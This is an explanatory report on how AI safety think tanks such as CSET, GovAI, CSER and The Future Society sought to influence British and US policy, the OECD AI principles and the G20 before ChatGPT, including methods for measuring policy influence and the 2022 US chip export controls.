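# How AI safety think tanks have sought to influence governments and international bodies, before and after ChatGPT

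## Who are these groups, and what counts as influence?

AI safety think tanks are nonprofits and university centres that work on public policy mainly because their staff believe that advanced AI could do severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. They worry mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of the groups are small, and even the oldest date only from the early to mid-2010s, when hardly any government had an AI policy. For years they relied on inside influence: private advice, seats on expert groups, and staff who moved into government jobs. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, politicians began to raise the subject themselves, and many of the groups added public advocacy, meaning open letters, polls, media campaigns and registered lobbying.

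It is hard to establish that these groups have had influence, though both their admirers and their critics assume they have. Admirers credit them with putting catastrophic risk on governments' agendas, while critics accuse them of bending those agendas towards the fears of a few donors.

### Five kinds of organisation

Think tanks have no tidy definition. *The Fifth Estate* (2016), a Brookings book on think tanks in American government, attributes this to their differences in size, funding, ideology and the balance they strike between research and advocacy. For AI policy, that balance is the most useful way to classify them.

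Some of these groups are mainly research centres, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of Oxford University, and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies AI among other threats to civilisation. They publish papers and train people, some of whom later advise governments.

Policy think tanks write for officials more than for scholars. The Future Society works on AI governance in Europe and the United States. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University but mostly serves the national security community in Washington. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises the British government on extreme risks, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) does similar work on AI in Washington.

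Campaign and lobbying groups openly advocate particular laws. The Future of Life Institute organises open letters and lobbies in the United States and Europe. The CAIS Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. ControlAI, which began in London, appeals directly to legislators and the public for limits on the most powerful AI systems.

Two other kinds of organisation are not AI safety think tanks in the sense above but take part in the same policy discussions. RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Brookings Institution are generalist think tanks that have added AI programmes to long-standing work on defence, economics or government. The AI Now Institute in New York and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London concentrate on present harms, including discrimination, surveillance, the treatment of workers and the power of large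 technology companies. They sometimes want the same rule as the safety groups for different reasons, which makes it harder to assign credit when the rule passes.

These types overlap. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from the study of science policy that applies across all of them. An "issue advocate" brings evidence that narrows the choice towards one policy, while an "honest broker" brings evidence that widens it. The same group can do either at different times.

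Many of the safety groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per dollar and has funded much AI safety work. A leading donor is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### Why some groups come in pairs

US tax law partly explains why these groups are organised this way. Many American think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts. In return, the charities may not take part in election campaigns and may lobby only a little. By default the IRS, the US tax authority, considers all the circumstances, including the time staff and volunteers spend on lobbying as well as the money, to decide whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. A charity that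 lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption.

Most charities may choose a numerical limit instead. Under the formula in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity's lobbying limit is 20 per cent of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes plus 15 per cent of the next $500,000. A charity that spends $800,000 in total may therefore spend up to $145,000 of it on lobbying. The limit never exceeds $1 million, so a charity with a budget of $50 million can spend at most 2 per cent of it on lobbying. Private foundations are even more restricted, because they owe tax on any money they spend on lobbying.

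A "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) has no such limit, and the IRS lets it lobby as its sole or primary activity. It may also campaign in elections as long as campaigning is not its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). The usual solution is to run both a charity and a 501(c)(4). For example, the Center for AI Safety does research and education as a charity, and the CAIS Action Fund lobbies. Founders have a reason to set up the 501(c)(4) early, because a charity that loses its status through excessive lobbying cannot then become one.

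These rules concern legislation. They generally don't cover advice to an agency writing a regulation, or most ordinary research. A charity can therefore do a good deal to shape policy without "lobbying" in the legal sense, so low lobbying figures are weak evidence that a group didn't try to influence policy.

### What the OECD, the G20 and the UN can do

National governments and the European Union can pass laws on AI, but most of the international bodies discussed in later sections cannot. EU regulations bind companies directly.

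The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, collects data, compares national policies and agrees on common principles, as it did for AI in 2019. The G20 brings together the largest economies under a presidency that rotates each year. It has no permanent staff, and its main product is the declaration leaders sign at the end of a summit. Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations. Its General Assembly can pass resolutions, set up expert panels and start treaty talks, but it cannot regulate AI companies.

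Most of what these bodies produce is soft law: principles, recommendations and declarations that states endorse but that are not legally binding. Hard law means statutes and treaties. Getting a phrase into soft law can help a think tank shape hard law, because officials who later draft a statute often use language that their government has already accepted elsewhere.

AI policy is made in many places. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite an inventory by the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, which lists 154 AI initiatives by national authorities and 166 by international organisations between 2015 and 2021. They call the result a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no central institution. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, think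 this suits a fast-moving technology, because if one forum stalls another can carry on. But it also makes influence hard to trace, because a group that fails in one forum can try another, and the same sentence may pass through several documents before it reaches a law.

### Four tests of influence

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) starts from an older definition of influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants from a decision and what is decided. Four tests come progressively closer to showing such a relation.

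*Access*, meaning whether a group was consulted, is the easiest to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, lists its outside reviewers, including GovAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, The Future Society, RAND, the Ada Lovelace Institute and some twenty-five other civil society bodies, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The list shows that each had a chance to comment, but not whether the text changed in response. Think tanks themselves still use access as a rough gauge. In On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* (2024), Guy Lodge, then at the British think tank IPPR, recalls that he took notice if the government failed to call his staff in at least once every week or two.

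*Uptake* means that the group's ideas or wording appear in the official text. This is better evidence, but a mention can be a courtesy. Tran and colleagues report a study of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, across all subjects, in which roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. They attribute the study to Love, who argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court. Measuring uptake also overlooks cases where a group succeeded in keeping a clause out of the text.

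*Preference attainment* asks whether the outcome moved towards the position that the group had stated. One can put numbers on this. Dür describes work on 15 European Commission proposals in which researchers placed each group's ideal outcome on a scale, then measured how far the government's position was from it at the start and at the end. In symbols, with *g* for the group's ideal, *s* for the starting position and *f* for the final one:

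gain = |*g* − *s*| − |*g* − *f*|

On a scale from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (strict licensing), if a group wants 10, the government's first draft is at 2 and the final law is at 4, the group has gained 2 points measured from the draft. But if the talks had collapsed, there would have been no law, and measured from 0 the gain is 4. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) confirms that assessments of success differ depending on whether researchers take this fallback into account.

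Ranking groups by how close the final decision came to their ideal can also underrate those with extreme demands. A group that asked for a ban may seem to have had little influence even if it moved the law a long way in that direction. Dür suspects this is why the United States appeared much less influential than the EU or Japan in one such ranking of the 1992 climate negotiations.

Influence is also hard to attribute when many groups want the same thing. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation, which preceded its proposal for the AI Act. Every type of non-state actor, including business, supported some mandatory requirements, although business wanted lighter ones. A law with mandatory requirements therefore gave nearly everyone who responded something they wanted, and most of them cannot have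 caused it.

*Counterfactual influence* is the difference between what policy became and what it would have been without the group. On the earlier scale, the law ended at 4. If industry would otherwise have pushed it down to 1, the group's influence was 3 points, more than its apparent gain. If a scandal would have carried the law to 5 anyway, and the group's stridency lost the law votes, its influence was minus 1. This is the measure that matters, but nobody can observe it directly. As On Think Tanks complains, people who claim that a think tank had influence rarely ask what would have happened if it had never done its study.

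### Process tracing, with an invented case

Researchers usually assess the counterfactual through process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision step by step from documents, dates and interviews. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) stresses that researchers should describe each stage well before turning to causes. They then compare the evidence with several explanations at once.

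Suppose that in May a think tank sends a ministry a memo. AI developers, it proposes, should have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. In December parliament passes a law with exactly that clause, and the think tank's annual report claims a victory. The group passes on access, uptake and preference attainment. Three other explanations remain:

- Officials took the deadline from European data protection law, which already gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach. The think tank may have copied it from the same place.
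- A large AI company had privately asked for the clause, because it preferred a duty to report to a duty to hold a licence.
- A serious accident in September convinced legislators that they needed some reporting rule, and this one lay to hand.

Collier sorts evidence into four tests by how much it can settle. Applied to the claim that the memo was the source of the clause, they look like this:

| Test | Evidence in the invented case | If the claim passes | If it fails |
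|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The minister's diary shows a meeting with the group in June | Slight support | Slightly weaker |
| Hoop | The ministry's drafts from before May lack the clause | The claim survives | The claim is dead |
| Smoking gun | An official's email pastes the memo's text into the draft | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker |
| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting file names the source of every change | Confirmed, and rival sources ruled out | The claim is dead |

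Archives seldom contain the last item, and even the hoop test can mislead. If an April draft already has the clause, the memo did not put it there, but the group may have influenced it through unminuted talks with officials since February. Dür warns that researchers easily conclude there was no influence when they find no record of it.

Later scholars have replaced these four boxes with probabilities. Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 3 that the memo was the source, then finds an unusual phrase from the memo in the statute. If such a match would occur 80 per cent of the time when the memo was the source and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, the evidence favours the claim by a factor of 8. The odds become 8 to 3, or about 73 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the memo was the source than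 if it was not. A match on the number 72 alone would hardly change the odds, because that number is widely known from data protection.

If the email turned up, it would settle where the words came from, but not what parliament would have done without the memo. After the September accident, parliament might have passed a reporting duty anyway, perhaps with a five-day deadline. Collier adds in a 2019 note that rival explanations can be compatible. Here, the accident created the demand and the memo supplied the text, so the think tank could fairly claim credit for the deadline but not for the duty.

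Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence, because it misses some links in the causal chain, and preference attainment to overestimate it, because other forces may have produced the same result. He recommends using both but admits there is no rule for what to do when they disagree.

### Who gains from a large claim

Most accounts of think tanks' influence come from people with a stake in the conclusion. Think tanks advertise their successes because, as On Think Tanks observes, success attracts funders and staff. Donald Abelson, a political scientist who studies think tanks, has heard a more modest assessment in private. In *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, he quotes the head of a Canadian institute as saying that "measuring our impact on public policy is virtually impossible."

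GPPi's *How Think Tanks Measure Their Effectiveness and Impact* (2023), which draws on interviews with think tank staff around the world, attributes part of the growing emphasis on measurable impact to funders' demands. A foundation that has paid for a policy programme also has its own reasons to want to hear that the programme worked.

Opponents also exaggerate a group's influence, though outsiders notice this less often. Dür points out that a rival may overstate a group's power in order to provoke a backlash. In EU trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained about the other's influence. A technology company that fears regulation, or an advocate who thinks talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, has a similar motive to portray AI safety groups as secretly steering policy.

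Accounts of influence can also understate it. A group may play down its role to avoid provoking a counter-lobby, and officials like to insist that they made up their own minds. On Think Tanks goes further, arguing that political, economic and social factors *always* outweigh what think tanks recommend. Its evidence is a list of defeats, including Brexit and the merger of Britain's aid department into the Foreign Office, which the country's development think tanks all opposed. But a list of defeats doesn't show how often think tanks succeed, and some of the losers may have prevented a worse outcome.

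## How did they reach national governments before ChatGPT?

In 2014 neither the British nor the US government had an AI strategy, and most people who feared severe harm from advanced AI worked at universities. Over the next eight years they sent evidence to parliamentary inquiries, answered agencies' calls for comment and briefed officials, and a few became officials themselves.

Governments had begun looking for advice well before ChatGPT. Zhang, Mishra and colleagues (2021) found in *The AI Index 2021 Report* that the record of the 2019–20 US Congress contained more than three times as many mentions of AI as that of the previous Congress. Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and more than 30 other countries and regions had published their own by December 2020.

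### Letters, principles and a research agenda

Much of the early thinking came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that people might be unable to control a machine far more capable than they are. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) opened at Cambridge in 2012, with the astronomer Martin Rees among its founders. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, was good at gathering signatures for open letters.

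In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Leading computer scientists signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Musk soon gave the institute $10 million for research grants. The signatories wanted researchers to change their priorities and did not call for legislation. The letter probably still made the subject easier to raise in policy circles, because officials could now point to respected scientists who had raised it too.

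Two years later the institute brought researchers together at Asilomar, in California, where they agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of participants. Some were very broad, such as sharing the prosperity that AI creates. Others were more specific, such as not cutting corners on safety in a race to develop AI and strictly controlling systems that can improve themselves. In August 2018 California's legislature endorsed the principles by name in a resolution. The legislature had clearly taken up the institute's work, but the resolution had no legal force.

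Two 2018 publications brought the work closer to what officials needed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by 26 authors from FHI, CSER, OpenAI and other organisations, described how criminals and hostile states might soon use AI for hacking, drone attacks and propaganda. Security officials could act on these warnings without taking a view on superintelligence. Allan Dafoe, who led GovAI when it was still part of FHI, published a research agenda on AI's technical prospects, its politics and the institutions that might govern it well. It contained many more questions than recommendations. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, used Dafoe's concept of "transformative AI" and looked for policies that governments could adopt immediately.

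### Consultations in London and Washington

In 2016, researchers from the Oxford and Cambridge centres sent written evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into robotics and AI. In October, the committee concluded that it was too soon for sector-wide regulation, but that scrutiny of AI's ethical and legal effects should begin immediately. It recommended a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. This outcome could have satisfied many other witnesses as well as the safety researchers. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had published its own plan for a "machine intelligence commission" months earlier.

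A House of Lords committee covered similar ground in 2017 and 2018, again with evidence from both universities. Its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, proposed five principles, the first being that AI should serve "the common good and benefit of humanity". The last Asilomar principle, headed "Common Good", refers to "the benefit of all humanity", but almost everyone who drafts principles for AI uses such words, so the resemblance is little evidence of influence. The Lords report also discussed criminal misuse of AI. The *Malicious Use* report had come out two months earlier, but only after the committee had finished hearing witnesses, so it cannot have put the subject on the committee's agenda.

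In Washington, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for public comments on AI in June 2016 and received 161, including replies from FHI, the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small research group in Berkeley. That October, officials published a report in which they judged that worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". But in a companion plan for federal research, they listed long-term safety and "value alignment", meaning that an AI system's goals match human ones, as subjects worth studying.

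Think tanks had another opening when Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST took comments on successive drafts in 2021 and 2022. The Future of Life Institute and researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity were among the commenters who wanted it to cover rare but very severe harms. The final version, published two months after ChatGPT's release but mostly drafted before it, advises developers to stop work safely where "catastrophic risks are present". This is the kind of thing the commenters wanted, but NIST's staff may have included it without their prompting, since engineers in many industries routinely halt dangerous systems.

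### A sentence in Britain's AI strategy

British groups had more success with the civil service. In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021), a report on extreme risks with recommendations on AI, biosecurity and how government manages risk. *Future Proof* notes that one lead author, Toby Ord of FHI, had advised the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science. The other, Angus Mercer, was the centre's chief executive, a former adviser in a secretary of state's office and a research affiliate at CSER.

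CSER answered the government's consultation on national resilience, and its researcher Simon Beard testified to a Lords committee on risk planning. The Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) lists Lord Rees, a committee member and CSER's co-founder, among the peers present that day. The committee later called for a Government Chief Risk Officer, much as Ord and Mercer had.

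On 22 September 2021 the government published its *National AI Strategy*, in which ministers said they take "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost any mental task a person can, and "non-aligned" means that its goals conflict with ours. The government also assigned the Office for AI, a small government unit, to coordinate departments' work on assessing long-term risks, and promised to monitor AI progress more closely. In *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, CSER noted that the government had affirmed the risk for the first time, and welcomed this as "significant progress".

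The sentence's vocabulary is better evidence of the think tanks' influence than the Lords' "common good", because in 2021 few people outside AI safety circles and a handful of companies spoke of "non-aligned" AGI. The promise to monitor progress also resembles a proposal that Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic had published a few weeks before, though by then the strategy must have been close to final. But none of this shows who drafted the sentence. An official who had read Bostrom could have written it without the think tanks' prompting, and so could someone who had talked to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, which had its own safety researchers.

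The strategy as a whole had other sources. The University of Birmingham (2021) traces it to a 2017 report on growing Britain's AI industry and to a "roadmap" from the AI Council, the government's panel of outside advisers. In the strategy's subtitle, the government promised to make Britain "a global AI superpower". The safety groups may well have won a passage in a plan the government would have published anyway. The passage committed ministers to very little. In July 2022 the same government proposed to regulate AI through principles that, at least initially, would have no statutory force.

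### A new think tank in Washington

The most consequential case was CSET. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch it. The funder set out its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). It expected more frequent demands for government action on AI and wanted officials to have good advice when those demands came. It also feared that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can feed an arms race.

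CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and had earlier worked at FHI. He also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. He hired mostly from the security field. His lead analyst came from the CIA, and Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown scholar of cyber operations, joined as a fellow. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy. The funder's grant page listed preparing staff for "key roles within the policy community" as one of the grant's goals, and CSET staff did later move into government.

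In August 2021 CSET announced another $42 million from Open Philanthropy, bringing its funding for 2019–2025 to more than $100 million. Open Philanthropy's own records instead list $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, a total of $46.92 million. The Hewlett Foundation also gave $2 million for a project on AI and cybersecurity under Buchanan, according to CSET's *Hewlett Foundation Grant to Support Cutting-Edge Research*. But Politico's 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes CSET as "funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy". CSET replied that it alone decides what to research and recommend. Whether such arrangements create a conflict of interest is disputed.

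By the time of the second award, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. The White House, the National Security Commission on AI and the Congressional Research Service had cited its work. "We've actually been impacting how things are going," its new director, Dewey Murdick, told Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*.

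The independent evidence for that was thin. Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a charity recommendation for donors, describes one public case. CSET researchers attended workshops while the Pentagon was drafting its ethical principles for AI, and the supporting documents list two CSET people as consultants. Founders Pledge says it found no in-depth analysis of what CSET contributed. Its recommendation also relied on the expertise of Open Philanthropy, CSET's funder, and it disclosed that it had received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy.

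### The argument for controlling chips

CSET's main contribution concerned computer chips. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and only a few countries make the machines that can produce them. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* cites an April 2020 Brookings paper by two CSET researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, on China's dependence on democracies for such chips. They repeated their advice in public that summer, warning that export controls would work only if US allies cooperated, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Limit China's Access to Semiconductor Equipment Through Stricter Export Controls* (2020).

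Khan (2021) gave the fullest version in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, which aimed to keep China buying foreign chips so that the countries selling them could influence it. China imported most of its chips and was spending about $15 billion a year to build its own chip industry. Its factories could not reach the state of the art without equipment, materials and software that only the United States and its allies supplied. If those countries withheld these inputs, China would have to keep importing advanced chips. The exporting countries could then refuse to sell chips for nuclear weapons design, military AI or mass surveillance, while still supplying ordinary Chinese businesses.

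The researchers then joined the government. Matheny worked on technology and national security at the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Khan moved to the National Security Council in 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses freedom-of-information records to show how Buchanan joined too. Matheny hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

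In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said he was convinced by research published in 2020 on "scaling laws", the consistent way AI models improve with more computing power, and then by OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He arrived at the White House in 2021 with a small group who shared that conviction, including Khan and Tarun Chhabra, another former CSET fellow. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan heard them out while most of the government was busy with the pandemic, Afghanistan and then Ukraine. In one meeting, someone called him "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had worked out the theory but that what they were doing was practice. The agencies did not reach agreement until 2022.

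### The October 2022 rule

On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the Commerce Department announced the controls. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) explains that sellers now needed a licence to send China any chip that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials would refuse licences by default. The data-exchange threshold meant that the rule covered chips designed to work together in data centres, where companies train large AI models, but not those in video game consoles. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology.

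Compared with Khan's paper, the rule looks like this:

| Subject | Khan's advice, January 2021 | The rule, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Deny China advanced tools, jointly with allies | Presumption of denial for advanced US tools; Japan and the Netherlands had not yet joined |
| Chip design | Limited controls on design software and intellectual property, as a fallback | Factories anywhere that use US technology may not make high-end AI chips for Chinese designers |
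| Sales of advanced chips | Broadly allow peaceful commercial sales; block military and abusive uses | Presumption of denial for every buyer in China, civilian or military |

The government did much of what CSET had recommended on equipment, but it restricted chip sales well beyond what Khan had advised. CSIS suggests that the government had learned from its own experience. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to a Chinese military computing centre, which then got them through shell companies. By 2022 officials had given up trying to separate military buyers from civilian ones. Khan may also have moved away from his published position by then.

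### What the documents show, and what they don't

CSET's researchers had publicly urged controls on chipmaking equipment more than two years before the rule, and several of them then held White House jobs that dealt with the subject. One of them says that he and his colleagues pushed for the controls, and that many of them had worked out the case in writing in 2019 and 2020.

Inferring that the rule would not have existed without them probably goes too far. Some tightening was likely whoever held those jobs. CNAS (2025) dates US controls on chipmaking equipment for China to 2019, under the first Trump administration, and relations with Beijing were getting worse anyway. The National Security Commission on AI had also recommended keeping China at least two generations behind in advanced chips, although Matheny was a member, so its advice wasn't wholly separate from CSET's.

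It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the group brought forward a rule aimed specifically at AI computing. In 2021 few people in Washington thought that computing power decides who leads in AI, and the condition on connection speed looks like the work of people who knew how companies train large models. Buchanan has an obvious interest in this version, but he gives Sullivan generous credit, and the dates are consistent with it.

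It is unclear how much of that credit belongs to CSET rather than to the people who worked there. Buchanan, who argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that the United States should focus on computing power, was a Georgetown professor whom any administration might have hired. The Washington Examiner, though critical, concedes that his and Matheny's ties to CSET do not mean that the think tank or its donors dictated their views. CSET has a stronger claim to credit in Khan's case, because he did his detailed work on the supply chain there.

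It is also unclear whether the policy served the purpose for which Open Philanthropy had funded CSET. Officials defended the controls by pointing to nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and Buchanan maintains that the controls make sense without any belief in AGI. In September 2022 Sullivan said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. This sounds much like the preoccupation with superiority that had worried Open Philanthropy in 2019. Buchanan answers that a lead gives a country time, and that a country which wastes the time gets "zero points". Even if the group had real influence, it may not have made AI safer.

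CSET also made recommendations on talent in the same years, but it had much less success where they needed Congress than where the president could act alone. Its researchers argued that the United States should make it easier for foreign AI graduates to stay, and Khan's paper called for better access to skilled immigrants. The Biden administration eased some visa rules in January 2022, which it could do without Congress. A House bill that year would have exempted foreigners with doctorates in science and engineering from the annual limits on green cards, but Congress dropped the exemption before passing the CHIPS and Science Act in July.

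### Why they kept quiet, and what that cost

The groups did not try to rouse the public, with few exceptions such as the Future of Life Institute's campaign against autonomous weapons. Open Philanthropy, a funder, gave one reason in 2019, when it worried that AI regulation "could be premature and might be harmful at this time" and that CSET might prompt it simply by drawing attention to the subject.

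Other possible motives are harder to document. The White House's 2016 report suggests that many officials still saw superintelligence as science fiction, and groups that depended on being invited back had to protect their reputations. Officials were more receptive to security arguments. Quiet work may also have met less resistance. Buchanan is proud that his colleagues finished some of the biggest measures "before the whole world woke up".

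But private advice led to very few binding rules for AI developers. When ChatGPT appeared, neither Britain nor the United States legally required companies to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities or to report the results. The groups had persuaded some officials, but they had hardly any following among voters, and few legislators had a reason to spend time on the subject.

The policies they won depended on who held office and on the agencies that had to carry them out. Buchanan concedes that there are "real questions on enforcement" of the chip controls and says he would now choose a different technical threshold. In November 2022 the chip designer Nvidia was already offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its leading AI chip with connections just slow enough to escape the rule. The government did not close that gap until October 2023.

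## What part did they play at the OECD and the G20?

In May 2019, about four months after CSET was founded, OECD governments adopted the first AI principles agreed between states. The G20 adopted the core of the text within weeks. AI safety think tanks had very little to do with the drafting. They became more visible at the OECD after ChatGPT, when OECD staff began to study the long-term risks that these groups had been writing about for years. Even then, it is hard to find a sentence in an official text that can be shown to have come from one of them.

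### How an OECD recommendation comes about

People without a vote do much of the early work. The secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff in Paris, writes background papers, organises meetings and often brings in outside experts. Officials from the member countries then negotiate a draft in a committee. The Council, on which every member country has a seat, adopts the final text. A recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that sign up to act on it, and later reports on whether they have.

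The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the steps that led to its adoption. The OECD held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form an expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee drafted a recommendation from the group's final paper, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The Council adopted it on 22 May.

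The committee approved its draft within weeks of the last expert meeting, so it probably kept much of what the experts had given it. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the committee and the expert group, which made major changes even less likely. Outsiders therefore had their best chance to influence the draft before March.

TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a notice from the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, explains that national delegations and the OECD's advisory committees nominated the members of the expert group. There were advisory committees for business, unions, civil society and internet engineers, but none for think tanks, so a group like GovAI needed a nomination from a friendly government or a personal invitation.

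### One seat out of 55

The OECD has published the names of the expert group's 55 members. Sorted by employer or by the body they represented, they look like this:

| Members from | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| National delegations and the European Commission | 33 | US State Department, UK Office for AI |
| Companies | 9 | IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Universities and public research institutes | 5 | Harvard, MIT |
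| Privacy groups and other civil society | 3 | Electronic Privacy Information Center |
| Trade unions | 2 | UNI Global Union |
| AI safety think tanks | 1 | The Future Society |
| Engineering bodies | 1 | IEEE |
| Other international organisations | 1 | UNESCO |

The categories are a little imprecise, because several people in the government seats were academics, OpenAI was still a nonprofit for most of the period, and one of the company members also ran a French research institute. But governments clearly held about 60 per cent of the seats, and companies held far more than think tanks did.

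USCIB, an American business association, reported afterwards that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had "actively shaped" the recommendation. USCIB was advertising its members' success, so its claim deserves the same scepticism as a think tank's annual report. But those companies did have people present, while FHI, CSER, GovAI and the Future of Life Institute had none.

The one think tank member was Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of The Future Society. The OECD listed him as co-founder of the AI Initiative, one of the think tank's projects. Cyrus Hodes, who had started the AI Initiative with him, may have been an ally. Hodes held the United Arab Emirates' seat as an adviser to its AI minister. Jack Clark and Verity Harding worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, which had their own safety researchers. So at least a few members must have known the argument that people could lose control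 of advanced AI.

The principles show little sign of that argument. Under the safety principle, AI systems should function properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, and should "not pose unreasonable safety risk". Developers and operators should keep records that let others trace a system's decisions, and should manage risks at every stage of the system's life. Nearly all of this could apply to an ordinary product such as a lift. The other four principles cover inclusive growth, human values and fairness, transparency, and accountability.

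The group's definition of an "AI system" may have mattered more than its principles, because a definition decides which products a law covers. A subgroup led by a Slovenian AI researcher and a Mexican telecoms regulator worked only on the definition. The OECD updated it in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, the European Union, the Council of Europe, Japan and the United States have used the OECD's definitions in their own laws or regulations, so non-binding work has shaped binding rules. The membership list doesn't show whether Miailhe contributed to the definition.

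### Eighteen days to the G20

Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019. It had been promoting common AI principles among the G7 since 2016, and two Japanese professors sat on the OECD's expert group. On 9 June, 18 days after the OECD Council adopted its AI principles, the G20's trade and digital ministers endorsed them, according to Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). At the Osaka summit later that month, the G20 leaders welcomed them as the non-binding "G20 AI Principles".

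The G20's adoption of the principles gave them a much wider reach, because China, India and several other G20 members do not belong to the OECD. Governments that disagreed on much else in technology policy were able to accept the same five principles, partly because doing so committed them to very little.

The eighteen days between the OECD and G20 texts left almost no time for new lobbying, so a think tank that wanted to change the G20's wording had to change the OECD's first.

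### The Future Society makes itself useful

InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles nonprofits, lists other advisory posts for Miailhe: member of UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics, AI expert at the World Bank and member of the OECD's Network of Experts on AI. The OECD launched that network in February 2020 to give its staff informal advice. Members could talk regularly to the people who drafted OECD papers, but they had no say over what governments adopted.

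The Future Society's most substantial job came from the Global Partnership on AI. France and Canada had proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and in June 2020 they and other governments launched the partnership, with its secretariat at the OECD. Experts worked in groups on subjects such as responsible AI and data governance. The Future Society and one of these groups produced *Areas for future action in the responsible AI ecosystem* in time for the first plenary in December 2020. The report reviews existing initiatives for gaps and recommends next steps for the working group.

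This was a better position than answering a public consultation, because whoever writes a new body's first survey has some influence over which problems its members notice. But the working group's experts were effectively co-authors and surely had ideas of their own, and the OECD states on its website that the opinions are the authors' alone. Nobody seems to have compared the report's recommendations with the projects the working group chose afterwards.

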